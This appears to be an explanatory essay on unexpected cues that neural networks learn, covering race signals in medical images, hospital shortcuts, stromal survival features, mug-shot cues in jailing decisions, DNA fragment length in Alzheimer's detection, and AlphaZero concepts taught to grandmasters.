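Radiologists generally assume that they cannot tell a patient's race from a medical image. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On chest X-rays from hospitals not used in training, AUCs for Asian, Black and White patients ranged from 0.91 to 0.98. Networks could also predict race from chest CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of the neck and hand.

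Gichoya and colleagues then removed information from the images to locate the signal. A low-pass filter keeps an image's broad areas of light and dark and discards fine detail, while a high-pass filter does the reverse. Performance with the low-pass filter fell sharply only once the images were badly degraded. With a strong high-pass filter, the radiologists on the team could not tell that the images were X-rays, but networks trained on them could still predict race.

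The researchers tried other deletions but could not trace the signal to any one part of the image or level of detail. Networks did better than chance on images of 4 × 4 pixels, and they usually did almost as well with one ninth of the picture as with the whole. When the researchers covered the regions that heatmaps marked as important, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or above.

They also tried to predict race from possible explanations alone, without the image. Body-mass index gave an AUC of 0.55, breast density 0.54, and the diagnoses attached to the X-rays at most 0.61. A combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65, whereas networks given the chest X-rays exceeded 0.95. The AUC was still about 0.94 among X-rays with no abnormal finding, so the networks weren't simply recognising diseases that are more common in one group. To test whether bone explained the result, they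 clipped the brightest pixels, where bone mostly appears. AUCs for Black patients were still about 0.95, though some bone may have survived the clipping. The expert panel in Lang and colleagues' audit later named conspicuous bones and the position of the collarbones as cues for race.

When the researchers trained a network on data with an equal distribution of diseases, its AUC was only 0.75. Disease may contribute more than the other tests suggest, or the balanced dataset may just have been smaller.

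Ruling out explanations one at a time also leaves open the possibility that many weak cues add up. In an idealised case, $n$ independent cues each follow a normal distribution with the same spread in two groups, and each cue alone gives an AUC of $a$. The best combination of them then has an AUC of

$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{n}\;\Phi^{-1}(a)\right) ,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Thirty-five cues with an AUC of 0.61 would together reach 0.95. Real cues overlap, so it would take more of them, but a network that looks at a whole X-ray may well have that many. Gichoya and colleagues accept that a combination of features could be partly responsible.

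### Partial explanations of the race signal

A study of heart ultrasound shows how a network can seem to recognise race by detecting something else. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) varied how closely race was tied to sex in their training data. The AUC for predicting whether a patient was White was 0.57 when each racial group had equal numbers of men and women. It approached 0.84, the AUC for predicting sex, as they moved towards a dataset in which every White patient was a man and every other patient a woman. Tying race to age had a similar effect. In the unaltered data, a list of the patients' other illnesses predicted race with an AUC of 0.62, about as well as the videos did.

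This explanation is convincing for ultrasound, where the race signal was weak to begin with. It explains less about chest X-rays, because age, sex, disease and body build together predict race far less accurately than a model can from the images.

In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) trained a model only on the number of pixels of each shade of grey in each X-ray. It distinguished Black patients from all others with an AUC of 0.77. The counts contain no shapes, but they can still reflect a patient's build or how the machine exposed the film. Networks given the full images reached 0.99 even when the researchers used one model of machine and kept its voltage and exposure within set limits, so those settings cannot fully explain the result.

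Lotter (2024) traced part of the signal to how hospitals acquire and process X-rays, and reported that mitigating these factors also reduced underdiagnosis. Sutariya and Petersen (2026) write in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* that technical factors, such as the view from which staff take the X-ray, are major contributors to the signal. Lang and colleagues' panel suspected that a similar link explained the collarbone cue.

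The race signal therefore seems to be a mixture of features, and nobody has a full list of them. An overseer who asked what these networks detect would get several partly correct answers that leave much of the signal unexplained.

### Beer, beans and knees

A third design uses a target that the image should not reveal. In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoided refried beans and which avoided beer. The AUCs were 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer (Medical Independent, 2025). The researchers had over 25,000 X-rays and did not attribute the results to chance. But they write, in a passage quoted in Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, that the models "are not uncovering a hidden truth about beans or beer".

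One likely explanation is that the network recognised which clinical centre each X-ray came from. Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, could identify the centre from the image with over 95% accuracy. Suppose that 20% of patients avoid beer at one centre and 60% at another of the same size. A network that used only the centre would predict who avoids beer with an AUC of 0.71. Sex, age or weight could also contribute, since drinking habits differ with all three and a knee X-ray may well carry traces of them. In this design, "unpredictable" means only that nobody believes the target directly affects the image.

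Blocking a suspected cue may not help much. Dartmouth Health, where the researchers work, says that when they prevented a model from learning one cue, it learned another it had previously ignored. Heatmaps were no safeguard either. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, an essay on the language people use about AI, calls the ones that accompanied the bean predictions spurious.

The knee study provides little evidence about any particular diagnostic model, but it is a useful baseline. The classifier for poor glucose control in Lang and colleagues' audit scored slightly lower than the knee study's beer model. An AUC of about 0.7 on a medical target is therefore weak evidence that the network has found a sign of disease, even when the result is highly statistically significant.

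### Does a diagnosis rely on race?

Concern about race in medical images grew out of a known disparity. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues (2021) found that standard chest X-ray models wrongly labelled sick patients as healthy more often when the patients were Black or female. Gichoya and colleagues suggested that the models might be recognising race, and wrote that models "appear to make use of this capability". Their own experiments don't test this, because the networks that recognised race so well were trained to recognise it. They also acknowledge that they did not establish any new disparities.

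Sutariya and Petersen trained probes to predict race from the representations of networks trained to diagnose disease. The probes' AUC was about 0.64, far below the 0.98 of a network trained to predict race. A diagnostic network evidently keeps only a little of the race signal, and its diagnosis may not depend on it.

They then tried to remove the signal by cropping each X-ray to a rectangle around the lungs, or by blanking out almost everything outside them. Neither change affected the race AUC much on X-rays from the hospital that supplied the training data. The results on X-rays from a different hospital were as follows.

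| Images | AUC for race | AUC for disease | Average gap in disease AUC between racial groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole X-ray | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Cropped to the lungs | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Blanked outside the lungs | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |

Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping because it weakened the race signal while barely reducing diagnostic performance. However, blanking removed the most information about race but did not change the performance gap between racial groups (last column), so the amount of race information in a representation is a poor guide to how unequally the model performs.

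Sutariya and Petersen summarise two other findings that weaken the argument that diagnostic networks rely on race. Glocker and colleagues found that networks trained to diagnose a single disease encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on everyday photographs, so learning to diagnose had added little information about race. The disparities in diagnosis also tend to disappear after researchers control for age, sex and the mix of diseases.

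There is some evidence that diagnostic models do use demographic shortcuts. According to Everyday AI, Yang, Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that the models that predicted demographics most accurately also had the largest gaps in performance between groups. But this is a correlation across models, and some property of their training could produce both the accuracy and the gaps. It is beyond reasonable doubt that networks can extract race from chest X-rays, but still unproven that ordinary diagnostic models rely on it to an important degree. The literature on race has no test as direct as the pneumonia experiment in which Zech and colleagues changed the link between hospital and disease.

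### Foundation models

Many developers now start from a foundation model, which is trained on a large and varied collection of images and can be adapted to many tasks. *SHORTKIT-ML*, which presents a toolkit for finding shortcuts in medical-image representations, warns that a shortcut in such a model can spread to every task built on it.

An early comparison suggests the concern is reasonable. Glocker's team tested a chest X-ray foundation model against their own reference model on 127,118 X-rays. RSNA's *AI Chest X-ray Model Analysis Reveals Race and Sex Bias* (2023) reports significant differences between male and female patients, and between Asian and Black patients, in the features related to disease detection. The foundation model also performed unevenly across groups. According to Sutariya and Petersen, it encoded race more strongly than the single-disease model did.

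*RoentMod* comes closer to testing reliance because it changes the image. Its developers built a generator that adds a chosen disease to a healthy chest X-ray and used it to test existing foundation models and models that detect several diseases. Adding one disease also raised the predicted probability of others. The models may have learned that certain diseases often occur together and used one as a cue for another. But some diseases look alike on an X-ray, and the generator may add more than its developers intended, as with the generators in the skin and eye audits.

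### Acting on a cue without a name

Overseers can do a lot to control for a cue they cannot describe, as long as somebody has recorded what it stands for. Zech and colleagues could balance their data without needing to know how the hospital showed in the image, because they knew which hospital each X-ray came from.

The easiest step is to report performance separately for each hospital or group, which would have shown that the 0.931 was inflated without any data from Indiana. Gichoya and colleagues recommend audits by race, sex and age for this reason, and want datasets to include self-reported race where possible. Developers can go further by balancing the training data. When pneumonia rates were equal across the training hospitals, the classifier scored about the same in Indiana as it did at those hospitals, so its developers would at least have known how well it would perform elsewhere.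 But balancing is impossible when every positive case comes from one source. DeGrave notes that training a network to ignore the source also fails in that case, because the network would have to discard the information it needs for the diagnosis.

Overseers can also restrict a model to the place where it was tested. In MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Haoran Zhang advises hospitals with enough data to train models on their own patients. A model trained this way can still use cues that differ between departments. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colours. Zech and colleagues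 discovered this only when they looked through the images by hand.

Each of these measures treats the cue as a nuisance, but some of what lets a network recognise a hospital or a patient's race could overlap with real signs of disease. Nobody can check the cue against an independent measurement until somebody identifies it.

Retesting at other hospitals can also miss a shortcut, because some shortcuts exist everywhere. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by inserting a chest tube, which shows on later X-rays. A classifier that had learned to recognise tubes could do well at every hospital that tested it and still miss a collapsed lung in a patient who has just arrived in the emergency department and doesn't have a tube yet.

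## Unexpected cues in scientific discovery

An overseer who finds that a classifier for collapsed lungs relies on chest tubes will try to remove that cue. Sometimes researchers instead pursue an unexpected cue as a possible discovery. This takes more evidence, because an overseer can reject a classifier over a doubtful cue, while a scientist has to resolve the doubt before reporting the cue as a finding.

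Researchers can check an unexpected cue in several ways. They can test it in an independent cohort, a group of people who were not part of the original study. This can rule out quirks of the original data, such as the marks that let the pneumonia classifiers identify the hospital. They can also build a simple model from the named cue alone, because a network's accuracy may depend on much besides that cue. Finally, they can check for confounders. For example, a comparison among women would have tested whether sex explained the link between eyeliner and low haemoglobin.

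The last step is a causal experiment, in which researchers change one thing and see whether another follows. A sign of a disease does not necessarily cause it, so for a blood test, the useful experiment may be to trigger the disease process in cells or animals and check whether the sign appears.

### The tissue around breast tumours

Pathologists grade a breast cancer by examining its epithelial cells, the ones that have become cancerous. They score how much the cells still form tubes, how abnormal the nuclei look and how many cells are dividing. The scheme dates from 1928 and has changed little. It does not cover the stroma, the supporting tissue between the cancer cells, although some researchers had suspected that it affects survival.

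Beck, Sangoi and colleagues (2011), in *Systematic Analysis of Breast Cancer Morphology Uncovers Stromal Features Associated with Survival*, measured both epithelium and stroma. Their software divided each microscope image into small patches and sorted them by tissue type, using a classifier trained on patches the researchers had labelled by hand. It then calculated 6,642 measurements per image. Using data from 248 Dutch patients, they trained a regression that gives most measurements a weight of zero to predict who would be alive five years after surgery.

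The researchers repeatedly resampled the patients and refitted the model to find which measurements mattered. Eleven measurements had weights that reliably differed from zero, and three of these described the stroma. These measurements were easier to name than features of a neural network, because people had written the formula for each one. The researchers still had to work out what the measurements meant in the tissue.

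The most heavily weighted stromal measurement was how much the difference in brightness between patches of stroma and their neighbours varied. Images with high values showed large blocks of stroma separate from large blocks of epithelium, much as in a normal breast. Images with low values showed thin cords of cancer cells running throughout the stroma, and these patients tended to die sooner. Another measurement detected dark spots from inflammatory cells, which earlier work had already linked to poor survival. The third was the length of the border between spindle-shaped and round nuclei, and nobody knew the biology behind it.

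Beck and colleagues then built a model from the three stromal measurements alone and tested it on 286 patients in Vancouver. Its predictions were associated with survival (p = 0.004), about as strongly as those of the full model. A model built from the eight epithelial measurements did less well (p = 0.02). The full model's score remained associated with survival after adjustment for age, tumour grade, tumour size and spread to the lymph nodes, but the researchers did not report this check for the stromal measurements alone.

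The Vancouver test was not fully independent, because the classifier that sorted patches into epithelium and stroma had learned partly from 51 Vancouver images. The researchers excluded the patients those images came from, but when they retrained the classifier on Dutch images only, the full model's predictions for Vancouver were no longer statistically significant. The labels on the 51 images recorded only the type of tissue, so they could not have leaked information about survival. More likely, the retrained classifier could not reliably find the stroma on slides prepared in an unfamiliar laboratory. Beck and colleagues suggest labelling 50 to 60 images from each new institution, which takes a pathologist about an hour.

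A further weakness concerns individual patients. For 190 Vancouver patients with two images each, the full model gave both images the same risk category in 69% of cases. It classed about 22% of the Vancouver patients as high-risk. If it classed individual images as high-risk at the same rate but otherwise at random, two images would agree

$$0.78^2 + 0.22^2 \approx 66\%$$

of the time. Beck and colleagues attribute the low agreement to real variation within tumours, since each image covers a core of tissue only 0.6 mm wide. Predictions were indeed better for patients with more than one image. The stromal cue seems to hold for groups of patients, but a single small sample says little about one person.

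### Faces and jailing decisions

US judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home, and by law they should base the decision on the risk the defendant poses. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, trained a network to predict these decisions from the defendant's mug shot alone. The mug shot accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the variation that any of their models could predict. Detention rates differed by 20.4 percentage points between the quarter of defendants the network rated most likely to be detained and the quarter it rated least likely. They differed by only 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes.

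Race, age and sex were obvious cues the network might have used, as were traits psychologists had studied, such as how trustworthy or dominant a face looks. Together with skin colour, these explained 22.3% of the variation in the network's predictions. People who tried to guess the judges' decisions from the photographs did only modestly better than chance, and the network still predicted well after the researchers controlled for these guesses.

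To find the rest of the signal, Ludwig and Mullainathan used a generator to alter mug shots so that the predicted chance of detention rose or fell as much as possible. The method resembles the altered skin and eye images, but the researchers did not name the differences themselves because they feared projecting their own ideas onto the pictures, as people do with inkblots. Instead, they showed pairs of the altered images to paid participants, who guessed which face had the higher predicted chance of detention and received feedback. Accuracy rose from modestly above 50% to nearly 70%. When the participants then described what they thought distinguished the faces, a sizeable share of them named how well groomed the person looked.

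A different group rated real mug shots for grooming, and the ratings correlated with the network's predictions. The researchers then generated new pairs of faces that did not differ in grooming. This time participants noticed that some were wider or puffier, which the researchers call "heavy-faced". Judges released well-groomed and heavy-faced defendants more often. Detention rates differed by 5.5 percentage points between the top and bottom quarters for grooming and by 7 points for heaviness. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not known of either pattern.

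Neither cue appeared to be a stand-in for drug use, mental illness or poverty. Ludwig and Mullainathan also asked people to play the judge in an experiment, showing each participant a criminal record and a mug shot randomly altered to look more or less groomed, or more or less heavy. Participants chose to detain the less groomed and less heavy-faced defendants more often. Because the alterations were random, they could not reflect the defendants' real circumstances. But the participants were not judges, and Ludwig and Mullainathan do not claim to have shown that the cues influence real rulings.

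The finding is about judges' decisions and does not imply that photographs reveal who will commit a crime. Ludwig and Mullainathan tentatively conclude that the face's influence reflects error by the judges. Using grooming as a cue would therefore be a flaw in a network that helped courts decide whom to jail, but a network built to study judges is useful because it detected that cue.

### From scores to named hypotheses

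Researchers now apply this kind of procedure to many other subjects. *Discovery and Hypothesis Generation with Unstructured Data* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026) divides it into four stages. A model gives each item $x$, such as a photograph or a document, a score $r(x)$. Researchers compare high-scoring items with low-scoring ones, and people or a language model name what separates them. Each name becomes a hypothesis $h(x)$, a property measurable on any item. Researchers then check whether $h(x)$ predicts the outcome in new data.

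One of Dell and Rambachan's examples comes from child protection in Michigan, where investigators decide whether to open a case against a family. They report Baron and colleagues' finding that 36% of investigators outperformed an algorithm trained on the recorded facts about each family. How the investigators used those facts did not explain the gap. The better ones may have noticed something during home visits and interviews, so the researchers look for it in the written case notes. Dell and Rambachan also list work on signs of disease in electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. They add that researchers have done little to compare the different ways of scoring, contrasting and naming.

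Fresh data from the same source are a weaker test than an independent cohort. A model that relied on the metal tokens in the pneumonia X-rays would have passed a test on new X-rays from the same source.

### DNA fragments in the blood

Dying cells release short pieces of DNA, called cell-free DNA, into the blood. Researchers hope to detect Alzheimer's disease from these pieces, and most have looked at methylation, the pattern of small chemical tags (methyl groups) on the DNA. Methylation helps control which genes are active and differs between cell types, so it can show which tissues the DNA came from.

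Prima Mente, an AI company that works on brain diseases, trained a model called Pleiades on 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA, each representing a DNA letter or a methyl group. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* (2025) introduces it as a model of methylation and reports that it detected Alzheimer's with high accuracy. Prima Mente then worked with Goodfire, which sells tools for examining the internals of AI models, to find out how the model detected the disease. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (January 2026) says that the researchers expected methylation to be the main signal.

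Researchers trained the Alzheimer's classifier on blood samples from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had a diagnosis. Patients and controls were similar in age and sex. Each sample contained millions of DNA fragments, and the researchers kept those from regions where methylation differs between relevant cell types. Pleiades turned each fragment into a representation. A second network combined the fragments within each region, then the regions into a single prediction for the person.

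Probes showed that the representations contained accurate information about both the methylation and the length of a fragment. To find out which the classifier used, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on Pleiades and estimated each feature's contribution from how the prediction responds to small changes in it. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. Biologists already measure fragment length and use it in research on early cancer detection, so the cue was easy to name, although they had not expected it here.

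Fragment length is plausibly connected to biology. Inside a cell, DNA winds around protein spools called nucleosomes, each of which holds about 147 base pairs (the "letters" of DNA). A typical fragment includes this DNA plus the stretch linking one spool to the next, for a total of about 167 base pairs. Fragments shorter than 147 base pairs suggest that something unusual happened to the DNA before or after the cell died.

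Goodfire also looked for these lengths in the geometry of Pleiades's representations. As fragments get longer, their representations trace a U-shaped curve, and the researchers argue that the model may devote extra capacity to lengths where the curvature stands out. But they describe 167 base pairs as a point of minimum curvature in their results section and list it among the peaks in their discussion. These descriptions contradict each other, so the argument adds little.

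### The test on 25 people

The most important evidence comes from a much simpler model. The researchers calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions, for a total of 2,478 candidate measurements per person. They took some of the length thresholds from the U-shaped curve in Pleiades but measured the fragments directly. They drew 100 random resamples of the 81 people and kept the 11 measurements that their selection procedure chose in at least 90 of them. They then predicted the diagnosis from those 11 with a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability. A good result from this model would be evidence about fragment length even if Goodfire had misread the network.

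The researchers tested the model on 25 people from a separate study, OPTIMA, which differed from the Oxford study in its participants' ages and in how doctors made the diagnosis. They built comparison models in the same way from methylation and from estimates of which cell types the fragments came from.

| Measurements in the model | AUC on the 25 people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
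| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell type of origin | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Length and cell type | 0.83 | 0.65 to 0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Fragment length probably does better than chance, since its interval lies above 0.5, if only just. Whether it does better than methylation is much less certain. The intervals overlap widely, and their widths imply standard errors of about 0.10 for length and 0.13 for methylation. If the two errors were independent, the difference between the AUCs would have a rough 95% interval of

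$$0.23 \pm 1.96\sqrt{0.10^2 + 0.13^2} \approx 0.23 \pm 0.32 ,$$

which includes zero. Both models scored the same 25 people, so their errors may be correlated, and this would narrow the interval. The correlation would have to be about 0.5 for the difference to become statistically significant.

Other work also gives reason not to dismiss methylation. Qu, Li and Zhao (2026), in *MethConvTransformer*, trained a model on methylation in brain and other tissues from six datasets, and it still distinguished Alzheimer's patients in an independent cohort. Their samples and methods were different, so the result does not contradict Goodfire's. But it suggests that methylation may have failed on the 25 people because of the small samples or the way the researchers summarised it.

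### Had anyone seen the cue before?

Some evidence already linked Alzheimer's to the length of DNA fragments, although Goodfire states that earlier research had linked the disease to methylation but not to fragment length. *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond*, a review of research on DNA fragments, describes an exploratory study that found similar total amounts of cell-free DNA in Alzheimer's patients and healthy older people, but significantly less in the patients at two typical lengths, around 166 and 500 base pairs. *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Alzheimer's Disease Genetic Research* also mentions differences in fragmentation and suggests that they could help with diagnosis. Goodfire's narrower statement that nobody had studied the question systematically is easier to defend.

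The earlier sign supports the finding because it came from a method that involved no neural network. However, *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer's Disease* found no significant difference in median fragment size between 35 patients and 35 controls (167 and 165 base pairs, p = 0.451). But an overall median is a crude measure. Goodfire's model uses the relative lengths of fragments in particular regions, which could differ between groups with the same overall median.

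### Other things that change fragment length

Many ordinary events change the length of DNA fragments in a blood sample. The review of DNA fragments describes an experiment in which healthy people had a higher share of short fragments half an hour after a meal and a lower share after two hours. In *Dynamics and Half-Life of Cell-Free DNA After Exercise*, exercise raised the concentration of fragments 100 to 250 base pairs long, and the concentration returned to its earlier level within an hour.

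Laboratory handling can change the fragment lengths too. *Evaluation of pre-analytical factors affecting plasma DNA analysis* found significant differences in fragment size among seven DNA extraction kits. Among 219 clinical samples, those processed immediately had shorter fragments than archived ones, probably because blood cells had burst and released long DNA into the archived samples. But three ways of collecting blood from 23 healthy volunteers gave no significant differences. According to *The ctDNA Paradigm*, damaged red cells and poor plasma separation can also alter fragmentation.

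This matters only if it differs between patients and controls, which it easily could. Suppose patients with dementia give blood at a memory clinic after breakfast, while healthy volunteers come to a research unit without having eaten. The patients would then have shorter fragments for a reason unrelated to their brains. If most studies recruit people this way, an independent cohort would show the same pattern, just as chest tubes appear at every hospital.

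As a precaution, Goodfire's researchers replaced each measurement with its rank among the regions within the same person. If fragments in three regions have median lengths of 150, 160 and 170 base pairs, and a different kit adds five to each, the ranks stay the same. However, a disturbance that affects some regions more than others can still change the ranks, and age may do this. According to the review, overall fragment lengths differ little between age groups, but the pattern around certain parts of the genome changes in old age.

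The researchers also tested their final model on people with Parkinson's disease, where it did no better than chance (AUC 0.51, interval 0.41 to 0.62). This counts against the idea that the model detects brain disease in general, or any patient who is frail and often sees doctors. But it does not show that changes in fragment length are specific to Alzheimer's. *The Length and Distribution of Plasma Cell-Free DNA Fragments in Stroke Patients* found that fragment lengths also differ between stroke patients and healthy people, and many older people with suspected dementia have had strokes.

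Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may track the disease or merely correlate with confounders, and that only laboratory experiments can establish a mechanism. But the company has an obvious interest in promoting the result, and its *Life Sciences* page more boldly calls it "the first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model.

### The larger validation

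The January report says validation in larger cohorts was underway. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection*, written for potential customers, also promises laboratory experiments and a publication. No results seem to have appeared yet. The *Life Sciences* page cites only the original independent cohort. The abstract of *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model*, a 2026 conference paper on Pleiades, does not mention fragment length.

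The width of an interval is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of people. To estimate the AUC to within 0.05 either way, instead of about 0.2, the researchers would need around 15 times as many people, which is still only a little under 400.

GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reports that Prima Mente is using Pleiades in a clinical study at 15 sites in the United Kingdom. Good results there would not by themselves confirm the fragment-length finding, because Pleiades also receives methylation data. To confirm it, the researchers would have to run the simple length model on the same samples, and record when each person last ate and how long the blood stood before processing.

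### How far each case got

| Step | Stroma and survival | Faces and jailing | Fragment length and Alzheimer's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent cohort | Yes, after adapting the software to the second hospital's images | No, all decisions came from one county | Yes, but only 25 people |
| Simple model of the named cue | Yes, three measurements | Yes, people's ratings of two features | Yes, 11 measurements |
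| Check for confounders | Partly, for the full score | Yes, for several likely ones | Partly, with similar age and sex in the Oxford group |
| Causal experiment | No | Partly, with participants in place of judges | No |

All three teams built a simple model, which is easy once the cue has been named. The causal experiment is the most demanding step. The work on facial cues got furthest with it because researchers can alter a photograph at random. They can't randomly give people Alzheimer's disease, but they could study the enzymes that cut DNA, or damage neurons in a dish and measure the fragments they release. According to the review of DNA fragments, biological explanations of fragment patterns risk being overstated without evidence of this kind, such as enzyme tests or experiments that disturb the process directly.

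These cases can't show how often an unexpected cue turns out to be real. Researchers published them because the cue looked promising, and a team that traces its cue to an artifact, such as the brand of extraction kit, has much less reason to write a paper.

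## Teaching experts concepts found in models

The researchers who studied stroma, mug shots and DNA fragments could describe each unexpected cue in words they already had. Existing words may not describe other cues, so experts would first have to learn the concepts behind them. Chess is a convenient subject for trying to teach such concepts, because people have named its ideas for centuries and the best programs play far better than any person.

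### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind, learned entirely by playing against itself, so any human concepts in its neural network did not come from imitating people. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a forecast of the game's result. A tree search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations.

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) trained linear probes to look for such concepts. They took some from the scoring formula of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and wrote 116 more, such as whether a player still has both bishops. The probes could predict many of these concepts from AlphaZero's representations with high but imperfect accuracy. Probes on an untrained copy of the network did much worse, so training had made the information easier to read. The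 researchers also tried to predict AlphaZero's forecast from the difference in pieces alone, and the weights for the pieces settled close to the values beginners learn.

Much of the network remained unexplained. Accuracy typically rose through the first ten of its 20 blocks of layers and then levelled off, which suggests that the later blocks either select moves or compute something that was not on the list. McGrath and colleagues also broke the network's activity into components without using any labels, and could not explain most of those in later layers. Stockfish's measure of threats became harder to read from the network as AlphaZero grew stronger. In the chess network studied in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, accuracy on human concepts fell from as much as 85% in early layers to between 50% and 65% in deeper ones. However, linear probes may miss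 concepts that later layers encode in a more complicated way.

Concepts that experts learn from one network may also fit the next one poorly. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starts and compared its replies in the Ruy Lopez, a chess opening. Two of the networks gave about 90% probability to one reply, and the other two gave over 85% to a different one. Many experts consider the two replies equally good. Networks with the same concepts could still prefer different moves, but the result is a reason to recheck a learned concept whenever developers retrain a model.

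### Searching for concepts without labels

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and human players lack. They assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction in one layer of the network, and used AlphaZero's own choices instead of human labels.

From any position, the tree search examines many continuations and settles on one. Let $z_t^{+}$ be the network's representation after $t$ moves of the chosen continuation, and $z_t^{-}$ the representation after $t$ moves of a worse one. If a concept $v$ explains the choice, it should be more strongly present along the chosen continuation. Schut and colleagues therefore solved

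$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^{\top} z_t^{+} \ge v^{\top} z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every } t .$$

As in a sparse autoencoder, minimising $\|v\|_1$ keeps most of the values in $v$ at zero, which favours a simple concept. A vector of zeros satisfies the inequality as written, so a usable version needs some margin. Each rejected continuation, including those that branch off a move or two later, adds more inequalities that narrow down the possible concepts. For a plan that avoids something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. The problem is convex, so a standard solver cannot get stuck on a solution that is only locally best.

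To find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late, the researchers used positions where two versions of it, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. They chose which layers to search by running AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network. AlphaZero's games spanned more independent directions in two of the later layers (8,269 against 7,857 in one of them). The researchers took this as a hint that those layers contained something absent from human games, although a direction is not necessarily a concept.

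### Filters for teachability and novelty

The search produced many candidate concepts, including some familiar ideas and some that applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues first tested whether another network could learn each concept. They collected positions that illustrated it and chose as the student an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of those positions. They trained the student to match the final version's moves on some of the positions and tested it on the rest.

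A student could improve just by copying a stronger player, so the researchers also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. These students improved much less than the ones that studied a concept. The filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

The novelty filter asked whether a concept was easier to express in terms of AlphaZero's games or human ones. From each set of games, the researchers extracted a list of basic directions, $u_1, u_2, \dots$, and tried to rebuild the concept from the first $k$ of them. The novelty score is the difference between the two errors:

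$$\min_{\beta} \Big\| v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i u_i^{\text{human}} \Big\|^2 \;-\; \min_{\gamma} \Big\| v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i u_i^{\text{AZ}} \Big\|^2 .$$

They kept a concept only if the score was positive for every $k$ they tried, which removed 27.1% of those remaining. Of every 1,000 candidates, about $1{,}000 \times 0.024 \times 0.729 \approx 17$ passed both filters.

A high novelty score means that the concept fits AlphaZero's games better than grandmasters' games, with AlphaZero's network representing both. A person might still have been able to think of the idea. Schut and colleagues say the concepts often combine familiar ideas in ways that break the usual human rules of play.

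### Four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried to learn 13 of the concepts. Each player worked on a different set of three or four. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions for the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

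| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Every player improved, and the combined score rose from 25% to 47%. The published gain for the fourth player is 6 percentage points, which would fit a score of 7 out of 16 rather than 7 out of 15. The preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023), gives this player's scores as 38% and 44%, so the 15 may be a misprint.

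The players did better on eight concepts, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. If eight scores rose by whole puzzles, two fell and the total gain was 11, the standard error across concepts must be at least 0.3. The average gain could still be more than two standard errors above zero, but the evidence is much weaker than it would be with a standard error of 0.12. If each of the ten scores that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight would have moved in the same direction about 11% of the time.

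The study also had no control group for the grandmasters, although it did include a comparison with random positions for the student networks. Some players could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions before taking the same final test, which would have shown how much of the gain came from the particular concepts. The players may instead have improved because they got used to the puzzles or learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility but think it less likely with players this strong, who routinely look for moves that are not obvious. They present the study only as a proof of concept.

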